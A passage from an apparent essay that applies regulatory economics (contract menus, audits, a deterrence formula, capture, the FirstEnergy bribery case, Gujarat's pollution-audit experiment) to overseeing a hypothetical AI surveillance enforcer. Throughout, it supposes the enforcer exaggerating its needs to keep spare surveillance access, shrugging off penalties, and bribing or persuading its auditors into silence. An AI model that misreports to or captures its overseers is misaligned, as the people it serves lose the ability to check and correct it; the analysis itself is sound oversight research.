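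An enforcer that needs 10 units takes option B, because option A would leave it short. An enforcer that needs 6 does equally well with both, so one extra unit is enough to make it choose A. The regulator can therefore tell what an enforcer needs from its choice, without inspecting any districts.

A water company's reward is money, which is mostly harmless, but the AI enforcer's reward is spare surveillance access, which the overseers wanted to limit. They could offer a safer reward if they knew of another that would motivate the enforcer.

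If they can't pay it at all, they lose most of the menu. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) studied the same problem without payments between regulator and company, and found conditions under which the best policy is a plain price cap. In the surveillance example, that would be one limit on access per district, whatever the enforcer says. A limit of 10 gives away the full 400 units if 6 is enough. Lowering the limit to 6 avoids that, but the enforcer then can't do its job if it needs 10. Amador and Bagwell also found that it is sometimes best to set the cap so low that high-cost suppliers drop out.

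Armstrong and Sappington describe a situation in which a regulated party has less to gain by lying. Suppose the enforcer can manage with 6 units of access only because it analyses its data more thoroughly, which takes a lot of extra computing power. If the overseers grant access and computing power as a package, an enforcer that exaggerates its need for access also understates its need for computing power. When the access it gains is worth about the same to it as the computing power it loses, it gains nothing by lying. Overseers could look for such pairs of needs, but they would have to know how one depends on the other.

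### When effort is hidden too

The overseers considered so far cannot see how much access the enforcer really uses. A utility commission usually knows more, because it can read a company's fuel bills, but it can't tell whether a high bill is due to an expensive market or a careless buyer. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise their 1986 model of this case, which combines hidden information with hidden effort.

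Suppose that the overseers can measure the enforcer's access, and that the enforcer can manage with less access if it analyses its data carefully. Careful work uses 1 unit of computing time per district. In hard districts, careful work needs 10 units of access and careless work needs 12. In easy districts, even careless work needs no more than 10.

If the overseers insist on 10 units of access in hard districts, they have to compensate the enforcer for the computing time. An enforcer with easy districts can then claim that they are hard, skip the careful work and keep 100 units of computing time. If the overseers allow 12 units instead, they owe no compensation, so the enforcer gains nothing from a false claim. But an enforcer whose districts really are hard will now use 200 more units of access to save 100 units of computing time. The overseers should tolerate some of this waste, and more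 of it if the districts are more likely to be easy.

The remedy is again a menu of contracts, this time with different ways to split a cost overrun, the amount by which costs exceed a target. In Laffont and Tirole's model, each of the best contracts makes the company bear a fixed share of every dollar over the target. A company that expects low costs will agree to bear a large share in return for a better payment, while one that expects high costs prefers to pass on most of the overrun. The contracts range from a price cap, under which the company bears the whole overrun until the next review, to one that repays every cost.

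### What an audit adds

An audit lets the regulator check a claim instead of paying for honest reporting. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who funds a business and can learn its profits only through a costly audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract under his assumptions looks like an ordinary loan. The owner repays a set amount, and the investor audits only if the owner says the business can't afford it. Insurers do much the same when they investigate only people who file claims.

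*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) applied this idea to a regulated company. The regulator audits when the company reports high costs, and orders a refund to customers if the actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. In the surveillance example, the overseers would audit claims of 10 but not claims of 6, because an enforcer that needed 10 and claimed 6 would only leave itself 400 units short.

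The overseers also don't have to audit every claim of 10. Townsend showed that auditing at random can be better than auditing every time, because it costs less and the risk of a penalty may still deter lying. If the penalty could be severe enough, the chance of an audit could be close to zero.

Townsend assumes that auditors never make mistakes, but Armstrong and Sappington show that even a poor audit can be enough if the regulator can set any reward or penalty. Suppose an audit of a claim of 10 is right only 51 per cent of the time. The overseers pay the enforcer 9,800 units if the audit supports the claim and take 10,200 if it doesn't. An honest enforcer breaks even on average, while a dishonest one loses 400, which cancels its gain from lying. The overseers can then protect all 100 districts and concede no rent, but they need a penalty about ten times the enforcer's allowance. If the audit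 is right 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of about 533 and a reward of about 133 are enough. When the law or the company's finances limit the penalty too tightly, the overseers must again concede some rent and lose some output.

### The deterrence condition

Several things can go wrong between a false claim and its punishment. A simple condition, much cruder than the models above, keeps them apart. An enforcer that weighs gains against losses has no reason to make a false claim if

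p × d × q × F ≥ g.

Here g is the gain from the false claim. Audit coverage, p, is the chance that auditors examine the claim. Detection, d, is the chance that they find it false if they examine it. Honest reporting, q, is the chance that they report it if they find it false. F is the penalty that follows, including anything the enforcer has to give back.

With a gain of 400 and a penalty of 2,000, p × d × q must reach 0.2. Suppose auditors examine half of all claims (p = 0.5), detect 80 per cent of the false ones they examine (d = 0.8), and report half of what they detect (q = 0.5). The product is 0.2, which is just enough.

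| Situation | p × d × q | Expected penalty | Does a false claim pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 400 | No, but only just |
| Detection halves to 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 | Yes |
| Detection halves, and auditors examine every claim | 0.2 | 400 | No, but only just |
| Penalty falls to 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | Yes |
| Penalty falls to 1,000, and auditors examine every claim | 0.4 | 400 | No, but only just |
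| Penalty falls to 300, and audits are perfect | 1 | 300 | Yes |

More audits can make up for weak detection only until auditors examine every claim. If detection fell to 0.2 in this example, even full coverage would bring the product to only 0.1. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of auditing can deter. An order only to hand back the 400 spare units is a penalty equal to the gain, so it deters only if the auditors examine every claim, miss nothing and report everything. Captured auditors would lower q, an enforcer that could outthink them would lower d, and an enforcer that could refuse its punishment would lower F.

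The enforcer must also be unable to guess where the auditors will look. If they examine the same 50 of 100 districts every year, the enforcer can safely exaggerate its needs in the other 50.

A penalty of 2,000 is already twice the maximum access the enforcer could receive in this example. The overseers would have to spread it over several years or take something else of value. They would also be taking it from the system that protects them, whereas a commission that rejects a water company's costs mostly hurts its shareholders.

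Armstrong and Sappington point out another assumption, that the regulator can commit to auditing. If the penalty deters every false claim, then every enforcer that claims to need 10 really does, and the audits never catch anyone. Sooner or later, someone will propose cutting the audits to save money. If the enforcer expects the audits to be cut, it has a reason to lie again.

Auditors can also wrongly accuse an honest enforcer. Suppose they contradict 10 per cent of the true claims they examine and, as before, report half of their findings. An honest enforcer that needs 10 units then faces an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 50 units. The overseers can compensate it by paying 50 more to any enforcer that claims to need 10, but an enforcer that lies about needing 10 would collect the extra 50 too. If they double the penalty to make up for poor detection, they also double the honest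 enforcer's expected penalty.

When most claims are true, false alarms make up a large share of the accusations. If auditors examine 100 claims and 90 are true, they will wrongly contradict 9 of the true claims and correctly contradict 8 of the 10 false ones. If deterrence eliminates false claims entirely, any remaining accusations will be false alarms. An enforcer that loses surveillance access because of a false accusation may miss a real attack.

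### Coal, gas and what commissions could check

American power plants provide some evidence on whether hidden information raises costs. In the late 1990s, many states made electricity companies sell their plants or move them into unregulated affiliates. Until then, many companies had passed their fuel costs on to customers by formula, so they gained little by finding cheaper fuel. After the change, plant owners competed to sell electricity and kept whatever they saved.

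Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared 87 coal plants that left regulation with nearby plants that burned the same type of coal and whose regulation did not change. The deregulated plants paid about 12 per cent less for coal than they otherwise would have, saving roughly $1 billion a year. They also bought from mines with thicker seams closer to the surface, where mining took about a quarter less labour. So at least part of the saving came from using fewer resources, rather than from a different split of the money between mines and power companies.

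Deregulation had essentially no effect on what gas plants paid for fuel, even though the same companies had owned them and the same rules had changed as for coal plants. Natural gas is much the same everywhere and trades at public prices, so a commission can compare a company's bill with the market. Coal varies in quality, is expensive to ship and has to suit the particular plant, and companies mostly buy it through confidential contracts. A company that overpays can blame its location or its boilers, and the commission will find it hard to prove otherwise. If regulation made all companies careless, the price plants paid for gas should have fallen after deregulation too. This suggests that waste was worst where the commission couldn't tell what a good price was. Cicala also found signs that commissions had favoured local mines, so ignorance may not be the only reason for the high coal prices.

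*When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Han, Houde and colleagues, 2021), a comment on Cicala's work under the same title, casts doubt on the 12 per cent figure. Using statistical methods that give less weight to extreme cases, Han and colleagues estimated the effect at between 3 and 5 per cent and could not rule out zero. Seven plants belonging to one Illinois company, Commonwealth Edison, explained the difference. The company had been paying far more for coal than anyone else, and about two thirds of the fall in its price came before it gave up its plants. Han and colleagues trace much of the fall to a contract it renegotiated in 1992, years before Illinois held its first hearing on deregulation. The original 12 per cent estimate was also not statistically significant once they allowed for correlation between plants owned by the same company.

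Cicala (2021) replied that deregulation should matter most for plants like these. They had long-term contracts at high prices, and he cites documents showing that they obtained market rates only after deregulation. He also found that both coal and gas plants cut the prices they paid for fuel by as much as they had previously overpaid compared with their neighbours. Some gas plants had therefore been overpaying too, which makes the contrast between the fuels less clear. Public prices may make overpayment rarer without preventing it.

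The comment is more convincing on the average effect, because an estimate that depends so heavily on one company is weak evidence about the rest. Han and colleagues think commissions may already have kept fuel costs down at the average plant through monitoring and incentives. That would count in favour of audits, but a good average would matter less to people living under a single AI enforcer. One company overpaid enormously for years under a commission's supervision, and that commission could at least see what neighbouring plants were paying.

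### When the overseers don't know what is possible

In the surveillance example, the overseers don't know whether the enforcer needs 6 units or 10, but they know it needs one or the other, and how likely each is. This is a strong assumption, and Armstrong and Sappington state it openly: the regulator understands "the precise manner in which his knowledge of the environment is limited".

Suppose the enforcer improves its methods until it needs only 2 units per district. It accepts option A from the menu, receives 920 units, uses 200 and keeps 720. Nobody audits it, because it didn't claim to need 10 units per district. Neyman's night watchman would keep improving itself, so any list of its possible needs could soon be out of date. Overseers would also have to audit some claims of low need, which is a waste of money under the theory.

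Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, asked what a regulator should do if it cannot say how likely the possibilities are. Their regulator minimises its worst-case regret, the gap between what it gets and what it could have got with full knowledge. If the regulator cares only about consumers, the best policy is to cap the company's average revenue.

The same reasoning applies to a single district whose protection is worth 20 units of surveillance. Suppose the overseers know nothing about how much access the enforcer needs, and set a cap of k units. If it needs almost nothing, they may give up to k units of access unnecessarily. If it needs slightly more than k, they lose protection worth almost 20 − k units more than the surveillance it would have required. A cap of 10 makes these two worst cases equal, so not knowing the enforcer's needs can lose them at most 10 units. They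 don't have to audit those needs or trust what the enforcer reports, but they do have to enforce the cap.

Even this method needs a known upper limit on what the service is worth. Households know roughly what they would pay for water, but the value of protection depends on how bad the threats are, and people may have to ask the enforcer about that.

### When the enforcer doesn't respond to penalties

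All of these models also assume that the regulated party wants something the regulator can take away. An AI enforcer might not mind losing surveillance access or computing power, or might be so committed to its task that no available penalty would outweigh it. F is then effectively close to zero for the enforcer, and better audits won't deter it. A penalty also won't deter an enforcer that sincerely overestimates threats, because it doesn't know that its claim of 10 is false.

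Developers could retrain the system each time auditors caught a false claim. This might work even on a system that punishment wouldn't deter, but it would also tend to preserve false claims that the auditors missed.

An audit can still diagnose the fault so that someone else can correct it. The terms p, d and q matter just as much for diagnosis, because they determine how long a fault lasts. If auditors check once a year and p × d × q is 0.2, they will take five years on average to find and report an exaggerated need, or ten if detection halves. Diagnosis only limits the damage from a false claim, whereas deterrence can prevent the claim. That may be acceptable for spare surveillance access, which the overseers can withdraw later, but it is much worse if the enforcer has misread an army's movements and destroyed its weapons.

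An AI system may be easier to diagnose than a company in one respect. A company's hundred local managers can each make different mistakes, so auditors have to visit many of them. A single AI system running all 100 districts would probably make the same mistake in most of them, so a careful study of five districts might be enough to find it.

An inspector who finds a faulty water meter can order a new one, but correcting a fault in Neyman's night watchman would require the major powers' consent, even after a correct diagnosis.

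## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture steadily shifts regulation towards the interests of the regulated party and away from the public's. It can stop auditors from reporting the faults they find, and stop others from acting on those reports. In the deterrence condition, it mainly lowers q, the chance that auditors report what they find. In Ohio, an electricity company paid $4.3 million to a man shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator, and under him one important audit never reached a final report.

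### Capture and its look-alikes

A commission can let a water company charge $10 million a year too much without being captured. The commissioners may have made an honest mistake, had too few accountants to check the figures, or trusted the company's estimate because its estimates are usually right. Each of these explanations should leave a different pattern over time. Honest mistakes favour customers about as often as the company. Mistakes due to a small budget mostly favour the company, which decides what goes into its filing, but they become rarer when the budget grows. Trust in the company's estimates is justified if independent checks keep confirming them.

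A regulator can consistently err in a company's favor without being captured. American commissions have for decades allowed utility shareholders a higher return than they seem to require. This looks like capture, but a commission that fears blackouts more than high bills would make the same mistakes without any influence from the company.

Moss and Carpenter, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people diagnose capture too readily. According to Philip Wallach's review of the book, they complain that most claims of capture are made without rigorously trying to establish a cause. They count regulation as captured only if the industry repeatedly and deliberately turns it away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry's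 efforts plausibly caused the move.

### Few winners and many losers

George Stigler, who had found that regulation had little effect on electricity prices, published a theory in 1971 that could explain this. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

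ProMarket (2021) traces the core of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise and others don't. A few producers can easily get together to lobby, fund campaigns and offer jobs to retiring officials. Customers are numerous, poorly informed and unorganised, so they usually lose. For example, S&P Global (2022) reports that the utilities of FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, collected $457.7 million between January 2017 and July 2019 through a charge that the state's supreme court found unlawful. They have about two million customers, so the average customer paid roughly $229. FirstEnergy had enough at stake to employ lawyers and lobbyists to defend the charge, but no household would hire a lawyer to save $229.

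Capture is usually partial, though on a simple reading of Stigler a captured regulator gives the industry everything it wants. Regulated electricity prices, for example, seem to have been well below what a monopoly would have charged. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, explained partial capture in 1976 with a model in which politicians need support from both the company and its customers. They raise the price until the extra support from the company no longer makes up for the support they lose among customers.

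Suppose electricity costs $10 a unit to supply, and customers buy 30 − p million units at a price of p dollars. The company's profit, in millions, is

profit = (p − 10)(30 − p),

which is highest at a price of $20. Let w be the support a politician gains from a dollar of profit, compared with a dollar saved by customers. For any w of at least 1, the price that wins the most support is

p = (40w − 30)/(2w − 1).

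| Weight on profit (w) | Price | Company's profit | Customers' benefit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 | $200 million |
| 2 | $16.67 | $89 million | $89 million |
| 3 | $18.00 | $96 million | $72 million |
| 10 | $19.47 | $99.7 million | $55 million |
| No regulation | $20.00 | $100 million | $50 million |

The price never quite reaches $20, because even a politician who strongly favours the company will accept a cut from $20 to $19. That cut costs the company only $1 million and saves customers about $10.5 million.

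The table also shows that such a concession may barely reduce the company's profit. At a weight of 3, the regulator can truthfully say that it has cut prices by 10 per cent, while the company keeps 96 per cent of its monopoly profit. Similarly, a captured auditor might publish a long list of faults, provided the audited party could easily correct all of them.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes Peltzman's later view, which is less absolute than Stigler's. Safety rules for medicines and banks may do more good than harm, even if they also help large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. So a rule that benefits the industry isn't necessarily a result of capture.

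### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Stigler and Peltzman treated the state as a single decision-maker. In a 1991 paper, Laffont and Tirole separated the legislature, which wants good regulation, from the agency it relies on for information. The agency sometimes finds proof that the company's costs are low. It can hide this proof but can't forge it, and the company will pay the agency to hide it.

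In the surveillance example, at even odds, an enforcer that needed only 6 units of access per district ended up with 320 to spare. Suppose an auditor now finds proof that 6 is enough. If the auditor reports it, the enforcer gets exactly what it needs and loses the 320 spare units, so the auditor's silence is worth up to 320 units to the enforcer. Secret favours are awkward to deliver, so suppose they lose half their value on the way. The auditor can then receive at most 160 for staying silent. The overseers can prevent the deal by paying the auditor at least 160 for the proof.

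They can also reduce what is at stake. If they protect only 60 districts instead of 80 after a claim of 10, the enforcer has 240 units to lose and the reward can fall to 120, but 20 more districts go unprotected. In the model nobody takes a bribe, because honesty always pays at least as well, but the public still has to fund the reward and accept any loss of protection.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review that concentrates on utilities, covers several ways to influence regulators, including bribes, revolving doors, informational lobbying and coercive pressure. The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. An official hoping for a job with a company may go easy on it, although tough officials who know the rules well are also attractive to employers. Coercion has an advantage over bribery because a threat doesn't have to be carried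 out if it works, whereas the company has to pay for a successful bribe.

Informational lobbying can sway regulators without false statements. Regulators get much of their data from the company they regulate, and a lobbyist who wants them to listen next year has good reason to be truthful. But the lobbyist chooses which facts to share, and customers seldom have the staff to supply the rest. Years of contact can also lead regulators to adopt the company's outlook. They talk to its engineers every week and almost never meet a customer, and may come to think that whatever keeps the company healthy is good regulation. This kind of capture is very hard to prove, because the regulators may be right.

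### FirstEnergy and the chairman

FirstEnergy owns three electricity utilities in Ohio. In 2016 it was losing hundreds of millions of dollars on power plants, especially nuclear ones, and it wanted the government to rescue them. Much of what followed is public because the company admitted it in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. In such an agreement, prosecutors charge a company but may drop the charge if it meets their conditions.

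The main regulator involved was Sam Randazzo, a lawyer who chaired the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) from April 2019 to November 2020. Between 2010 and January 2019, FirstEnergy paid more than $22 million to companies he owned. For much of that time he was also general counsel to an association of large industrial electricity users, which often opposed FirstEnergy. In 2015 FirstEnergy agreed to pay him more, and in exchange the association dropped its opposition to a settlement before the commission.

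On 17 December 2018, Randazzo emailed FirstEnergy the announcement of a vacancy at the commission. Two executives visited his home the next day to discuss the job and the remaining payments under his consulting agreement. The day after that, he texted them a list of payments for 2019 to 2024, totalling $4,333,333. FirstEnergy was not legally required to pay early, but it wired the whole sum on 2 January 2019. It has admitted that it expected official favours in return. The payment was about $2.17 per customer. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature would have offered the regulator more than FirstEnergy did, but a real commissioner earns a fixed salary.

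FirstEnergy and its power-plant subsidiary also paid more than $59 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. In July 2019 the legislature passed House Bill 6, which Randazzo had helped to draft. WYSO's *State regulators order FirstEnergy to pay $250M penalty to Ohio customers* reports that the law provided $1 billion for two nuclear plants, subsidised two coal plants and gutted the state's standards for renewable energy and energy efficiency. Another clause guaranteed FirstEnergy's utilities the revenue they had earned in 2018, a year of high sales. The subsidies, the weakened support for substitutes and the guaranteed revenue fit Stigler's account of what industries seek from the state.

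FirstEnergy also had to file a new rate case in 2024 and expected to lose revenue, a problem executives called the "Ohio hole". On 15 November 2019 an executive wrote that Randazzo would deal with it the following Thursday. That Thursday, the commission dropped the filing requirement. The next day FirstEnergy's chief executive sent Randazzo a picture of the company's rising share price with a note of thanks.

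By Moss and Carpenter's standard, this is unusually good evidence of capture, because the company's intention is on record. But the admissions are the company's own. In December 2023, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced in *Grand jury indicts former state public utilities chairman for federal bribery* that a federal grand jury had charged Randazzo with 11 counts, including bribery. He died in 2024, before any trial. The state tried the former chief executive, Charles Jones, and the former chief lobbyist, Michael Dowling, but in March 2026 the jury could not agree after nine days. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that a grand jury charged them again in June.

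The two sides at the trial disputed whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. Ohio's former lieutenant governor also testified that the two men were still pushing for someone else to get the job. Both points could matter a great deal for a bribery conviction, but they matter less for capture, because either way the state gave the job of regulating FirstEnergy to a man whose companies had received $22 million from it.

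### What happened to the audits

The charge that raised $457.7 million was called the distribution modernization rider (a rider is an extra item on the bill). In 2018 the commission brought in Oxford Advisors to monitor how FirstEnergy used the money. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Motion for a Subpoena Duces Tecum to PUCO Auditor Oxford Advisors* (2021) gives a history of that audit. The consumers' counsel is a state office that represents households in utility cases, so this is one side's account, though it relies heavily on the commission's documents.

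In October 2018, Oxford told the commission's staff in an unpublished report that it would likely recommend temporary limits on dividends and an end to the Ohio utilities' participation in a cash pool shared with other FirstEnergy companies. Its public report in June 2019, two months after Randazzo took over, contained no recommendations. Oxford did report that the rider money had gone into the pool, where the other companies could borrow it, and that the pool had helped to pay dividends to FirstEnergy. Within a week, the state supreme court struck down the rider. Customers got no refund because the commission had refused in 2016 to make the charge refundable.

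Oxford's final report was due on 25 February 2020, and the commission's staff asked for five more weeks. On 26 February the commission dismissed the case instead, and Oxford never filed the report. A week later, FirstEnergy's chief executive wrote in a text message that people at the commission were asking whether Randazzo worked for them or for FirstEnergy. One reason he gave was "burning the DMR final report" (the DMR was the rider). The court had already abolished the charge, which was an innocent argument for closing the case, but the audit was supposed to establish what FirstEnergy had done with the money, and that was still unresolved.

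Federal prosecutors charged Householder in July 2020. Kowalski's *Former Ohio regulator linked to $4M payoff directed agency to limit response* uses internal emails to reconstruct the commission's reaction. The commission did nothing for seven weeks. After bad publicity in September, Randazzo suggested ordering FirstEnergy to show that customers had not paid for the House Bill 6 campaign, which left the company to investigate itself. In November the commission announced an audit of whether FirstEnergy kept its regulated and unregulated businesses apart, but staff told the firms bidding for the work to leave out anything related to House Bill 6.

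Audits found more after Randazzo resigned that month. Blue Ridge Consulting had checked a different charge and concluded that FirstEnergy's calculation was "not unreasonable". The commission then asked for a closer look, and Blue Ridge found more than 20 payments to organisations connected with Randazzo, according to the Office of Rep. Sykes (2025), which described its auditor's testimony. A federal regulator found in 2022 that FirstEnergy had disguised lobbying expenses and wrongly included some in its transmission charges, according to a letter from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2022). The commission hired a new auditor, Daymark, for the rider in June 2021, almost two years after that charge ended, and the delay may have mattered. The Toledo Blade (2022) reported that Daymark could not rule out that the money had gone to the political campaign.

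Whoever decides what auditors may examine can protect a company even if every auditor is honest. In this case, dismissing the rider case reduced p, the coverage of audits, and the instruction to bidders would have reduced d, the chance of detecting the misconduct.

### Exposure and punishment

The FBI exposed the scheme. Its July 2020 complaint drew on evidence that ordinary auditors don't collect, such as 84 phone contacts between FirstEnergy's chief executive and Householder, according to PBS's *Former chair of Ohio utility regulator surrenders in $60 million bribery scheme*. Agents searched Randazzo's home on 16 November 2020. FirstEnergy disclosed its payment to him later that week, and he resigned.

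The commission eventually had four investigations under way, but it suspended them from August 2022 to February 2024 at the federal prosecutor's request (PUCO, 2024). Limpf reports in *Consumers' Counsel seeks to continue FirstEnergy probe* that the consumers' counsel objected, arguing that the prosecutor had asked only for a six-month pause in gathering evidence and that audits could continue without harming the criminal case.

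On 19 November 2025 the commission ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay $250.7 million. It required them to give customers three times the $60 million FirstEnergy had spent on the House Bill 6 campaign, and added penalties for breaking rules on disclosure and on separating the businesses. In January 2026 it approved a settlement that replaced the penalties with larger payments to customers and ended the investigations. The table uses figures from PUCO (2025) and PUCO's *Resolutions you can stick to* (2026).

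| | Order of November 2025 | Settlement of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution to customers | $179.99 million | $249 million |
| Refund of improper charges | $6.64 million plus interest | $6.6 million plus about $6.2 million in interest |
| Penalties paid to the state | $64.07 million | None |
| Help for low-income customers | None | $20 million |
| Payment to an association of energy suppliers | None | $5 million |

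With interest, the settlement comes to about $287 million. FirstEnergy also agreed to pay $350 million to federal authorities and the state, for a total of around $637 million. That is less than the $1 billion or more in nuclear subsidies that the law provided for before the legislature repealed them in 2021. The comparison is rough, because FirstEnergy expected to give up the plants and would not have received all the benefit. Still, if the law had survived, penalties of this size might not have deterred a company that hoped to keep the whole sum, even if it was certain to be punished.

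### A public advocate with standing

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the relationship between regulator and company. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to bring a case. The company would then have to capture both the regulator and the group. Other groups could compete for the role, which would make capture harder because a group that became lenient with the company would risk being replaced.

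The Ohio Consumers' Counsel has part of this. It helped persuade the supreme court to strike down the rider, and in September 2020 it asked for the audits that the commission later ordered. It obtained the text message about "burning" the report through a subpoena in another case. According to its own account, *OCC's Five-Year Fight Pays Off*, it questioned former executives and lobbyists under oath after the investigations resumed in 2024. It had asked for $544 million and got about half, then helped negotiate the larger settlement.

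But the counsel cannot issue its own subpoenas and has to ask the commission to sign them, even when the commission's conduct is in question. When the counsel tried to question Oxford about the missing report, a commission examiner refused to allow it. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Application for Review* was its eleventh appeal against that examiner's rulings in cases about FirstEnergy. Access to information may still be unequal. *Rep. Brennan Praises Ohio Consumers' Counsel for Standing Up for Ratepayers*, a statement published by the Ohio House of Representatives, cites a report that commission staff kept pressing auditors to soften criticism and that utilities often saw draft audits long before the counsel did.

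The association of industrial users shows how a third party can fail. It had the money and expertise to oppose FirstEnergy, but stopped doing so after the company raised the pay of the association's lawyer. Prosecutors alleged that Randazzo also kept at least a million dollars meant for the association, so its members may have been victims of the arrangement too. The November 2025 order included an $18.93 million penalty for failing to disclose FirstEnergy's side agreement with the association. Secret settlements are therefore a weak point in Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, and it would be sensible to add a ban on them.

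### Who might capture an AI enforcer's auditors

The developers of an AI enforcer and the states that sponsor it would be the most familiar sources of capture. A developer would not want auditors to find expensive faults in its system, and a government would not object if they overlooked a bias in its favour. Stigler's imbalance would be extreme, with a few companies and governments on one side and billions of people on the other. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects big technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are the best organised of those affected. He would rather leave AI to general law on matters such as fraud and harm, which judges develop case by case. This is harder to do for an AI enforcer, because its special powers would need special rules, which interested parties would try to influence.

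Rival sponsors could watch each other. Chinese auditors would have good reason to report a bias towards the United States, and American auditors would have good reason to report a bias towards China. Neither would have much reason to report that the enforcer favoured both countries over everyone else. A public advocate for the countries outside the agreement could do that, with its own power to demand records. People who capture auditors also leave evidence that investigators know how to look for, such as payments, appointments and messages.

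An AI enforcer might instead capture its auditors itself, either to keep surplus powers or just because it believed their criticism was hindering its work. It could offer favours that take almost none of its resources, such as extra protection for an auditor's home town. In the earlier example, favours lost half their value on the way. If they were instead worth three times the resources the enforcer used to provide them, an auditor could receive favours worth up to 960 for staying silent about 320 spare units. The overseers would have to match that with a reward for honest reporting.

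Persuasion would be harder to detect than favours. An auditor whom the enforcer had talked out of a correct finding would sincerely report that nothing was wrong. The auditor's bank account would show no bribe, and there might be no human accomplice to confess. The overseers could require a complete record of contact between the enforcer and its auditors that a public advocate could read. This would be easier than recording every conversation between a company's staff and its regulator, but anyone who read the record would be exposed to the same arguments.

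Auditors might also come to defer to the enforcer without anyone trying to influence them. Suppose the two disagree 200 times a year and the enforcer is right in 95 per cent of those disputes. An auditor who knows this should probably give way in any single dispute. But auditors who always give way will miss all 10 of the enforcer's errors, and won't notice if the number rises to 40. This isn't capture by Moss and Carpenter's definition, because nobody intends it, but the people living under the enforcer would bear the same errors as if somebody did.

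A random check can show whether the auditors' deference to the enforcer is justified or just habit. Each year, they could pick 20 of the 200 disputes at random and investigate each until they knew who was right. They would expect to find one error if the enforcer was still right 95 per cent of the time, and four if it had fallen to 80 per cent. If they raised the alarm at four or more errors, they would detect the decline within a year about 60 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 2 years out of 100. The check works only if they can settle those 20 disputes without asking the enforcer for the answer.

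## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Most auditors are chosen and paid by the company they examine. The payment is open, unlike FirstEnergy's hidden payments to Ohio's future chief regulator, but an auditor who wants the same job next year still has a reason to find very little wrong, even if nobody offers a bribe.

### Audits, inspections, certificates and regulators

A water company may have to deal with an inspector, an auditor, a certifier and a continuing regulator, four roles that people often confuse. An inspector works for a public authority that has the right to enter the treatment works and can usually act on what the inspector finds. An auditor only reports to someone else, who decides what to do. A certifier issues a pass for a fixed period, and customers normally see only the pass. A continuing regulator, such as a utility commission, writes rules, hears complaints and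 sets prices all year round.

In the deterrence condition, auditors supply detection (d) and honest reporting (q). Someone else usually decides how much they examine (p) and imposes the penalty (F).

Neyman's plan for the major powers to verify how developers build the night watchman is closest to a certificate. Certificates go out of date when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a certificate should name the version and safety settings it covers, and lapse or go back for review when they change materially. A certificate for an enforcer that keeps improving itself might lapse every few weeks, so the enforcer's founders would need auditors who keep coming back.

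### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired a private firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper: a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could keep a client for at most three consecutive years, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

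Hardly anyone involved trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of properly auditing a textile plant at about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and in interviews plants and auditors said that 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300) could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board barely reviewed the reports because it considered them inaccurate. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them, but lost.

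Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so it did not come from the plant.
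- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck but had no warning of the visit, which typically came about ten days after their own.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

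The researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so a shortage of honest auditors was not the main problem.

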